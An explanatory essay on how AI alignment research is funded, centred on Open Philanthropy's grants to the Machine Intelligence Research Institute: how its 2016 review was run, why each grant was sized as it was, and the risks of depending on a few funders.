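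In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, several recommenders each state how much value they expect from successive amounts of money for each applicant, and software combines their answers into a set of grants. Suppose a recommender values successive payments of $100,000 to a theory group at 10, 6 and 2, and to an auditing group at 7, 5 and 4. With $400,000 to give, she would make two payments to each. The same reasoning produced the 7–3 split. Unlike a score out of ten, her values show the point at which she would rather give the next payment to someone else.

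The Long-Term Future Fund relies on a small team of fund managers and makes many of its grants to individuals. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in 2025, combines public money with contributions from companies and charities, and it publishes a list of the research problems it wants people to work on. Such a list helps newcomers find a useful problem. It also partly determines how money is divided among directions before any applications arrive, because people with other ideas may not apply.

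An organisation with several funders can still get most of its budget from one or two of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, is an example. According to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Two funders had therefore supplied 83 per cent of the total.

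A dominant funder can shape a field without meaning to. Researchers learn which topics it likes and describe their plans accordingly. Other donors may treat its grants as a sign of quality and its refusals as a warning. A group it wrongly rejects may close before anyone can show the mistake. A second funder helps little if both ask the same few experts for advice.

Open Philanthropy recognised some of these risks in its early decisions on MIRI. It chose the size of its first grant partly to avoid signalling too strong an endorsement, and it said it supported research it doubted partly because it valued having different approaches in the field. In 2017 it said it aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. By 2020 its share had risen to roughly 60 per cent of the budget predicted for 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2020).

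A matching grant is another way to limit one funder's influence. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $1.6 million in donations to MIRI. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, so MIRI received the full match. Matching makes a large grant depend on many people's decisions, but these donors judge the organisation as a whole, and few are likely to have read its technical papers.

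Public money could also reduce a field's dependence on a few rich people. Some worry that it would make things worse, because officials who can't judge alignment research would defer to whoever the field currently regards as an expert, and a large budget would attract weak projects. Others reply that private funders also rely on superficial signs of quality, and that universities have long supported specialised work that politicians don't understand. The worry seems strongest for fuzzy research, where weak projects are hard to spot, and much less serious for work that an outsider can test.

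### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to support Agent Foundations, then MIRI's main line of research. Agent Foundations is mathematical work on how an ideal reasoning system should behave, for example how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. MIRI worked largely outside universities, and few people were clearly qualified to judge its research.

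Open Philanthropy therefore organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy had asked for this preference because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, and to avoid older papers that one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have worked on.

Two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, on logical induction, had no outside review because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss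 it.

Most reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, with one notable exception among the papers. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for making AI safe. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the approach behind today's systems.

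MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence against the research. But a group that expects bad reviews whatever it does also leaves the funder no way to find out that its work is poor. Open Philanthropy said it couldn't find a compelling alternative test.

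Open Philanthropy considered any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year defensible, and settled on $500,000 for one year. One reason was that it was uncertain, because Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It also wanted some people in the field to look for ways in which standard approaches could fail, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the problem of aligning AI with human values. A minor reason was that MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

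Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. To renew it then, the funder would probably need to see a stronger case that the research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning work, or some other positive impact.

The larger grant came sooner than that. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in safety had written a very positive review of the work on logical induction, which had received no outside review the year before. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was so enthusiastic. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less about what a large one would signal.

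| Year | Grant | Average per year | How Open Philanthropy chose the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.5 million | To show partial support |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | To cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years, on top of the 2017 grant | $1.33 million | Combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | $3.85 million | Combined judgements of the same committee |

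The 2017 decision resembles a golden ticket, since Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research after weighing its advisers' opinions. It argued that the research now had a more credible chance of proving extremely valuable, and said it would not usually give a laboratory so much because of one review. That is a sensible way to judge a long shot, but the weight the review deserved depends on the number of people Open Philanthropy had approached, which the published explanation doesn't give. If each qualified reader has a 10 per cent chance of loving a mediocre paper, asking ten of them will produce at least one enthusiast 65 per cent of the time.

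The enthusiastic review was good evidence that the mathematics was impressive, but it did not answer Open Philanthropy's other original doubt, which was whether the research would make AI safer.

In the same year, MIRI started a new programme to find foundations for building AI systems that would be easier to align than those trained by standard machine learning. It kept most of this work private, which made it even harder for outsiders to assess. In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, executive director Nate Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

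The programme's failure does not show that the 2016 reviewers were right. They had reviewed different research, and one failed long shot is weak evidence that funding it was a mistake. It is fairer to criticise Open Philanthropy for renewing early without publishing, alongside the 2017 decision, what it would expect to see by 2020 if the long shot was working. Without such a record, even Open Philanthropy would have found it hard to learn much from the outcome.

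Open Philanthropy's money was for general support, so MIRI was free to change course. MIRI became increasingly doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names public communication and policy change as its new top priority. MIRI (2025) describes teams working on those two goals and only a small amount of technical alignment research. A grant tied to the original project might have kept people working on it after their leaders had stopped believing in it. But a funder who chose MIRI for its mathematics would have been supporting a campaign for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

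MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Moskovitz gave it $10 million in early 2026, more than five times as much as all the individual donors to its December appeal combined. MIRI was a different kind of organisation by then, so the gift is not a later judgement of the mathematics that Open Philanthropy had reviewed ten years earlier.
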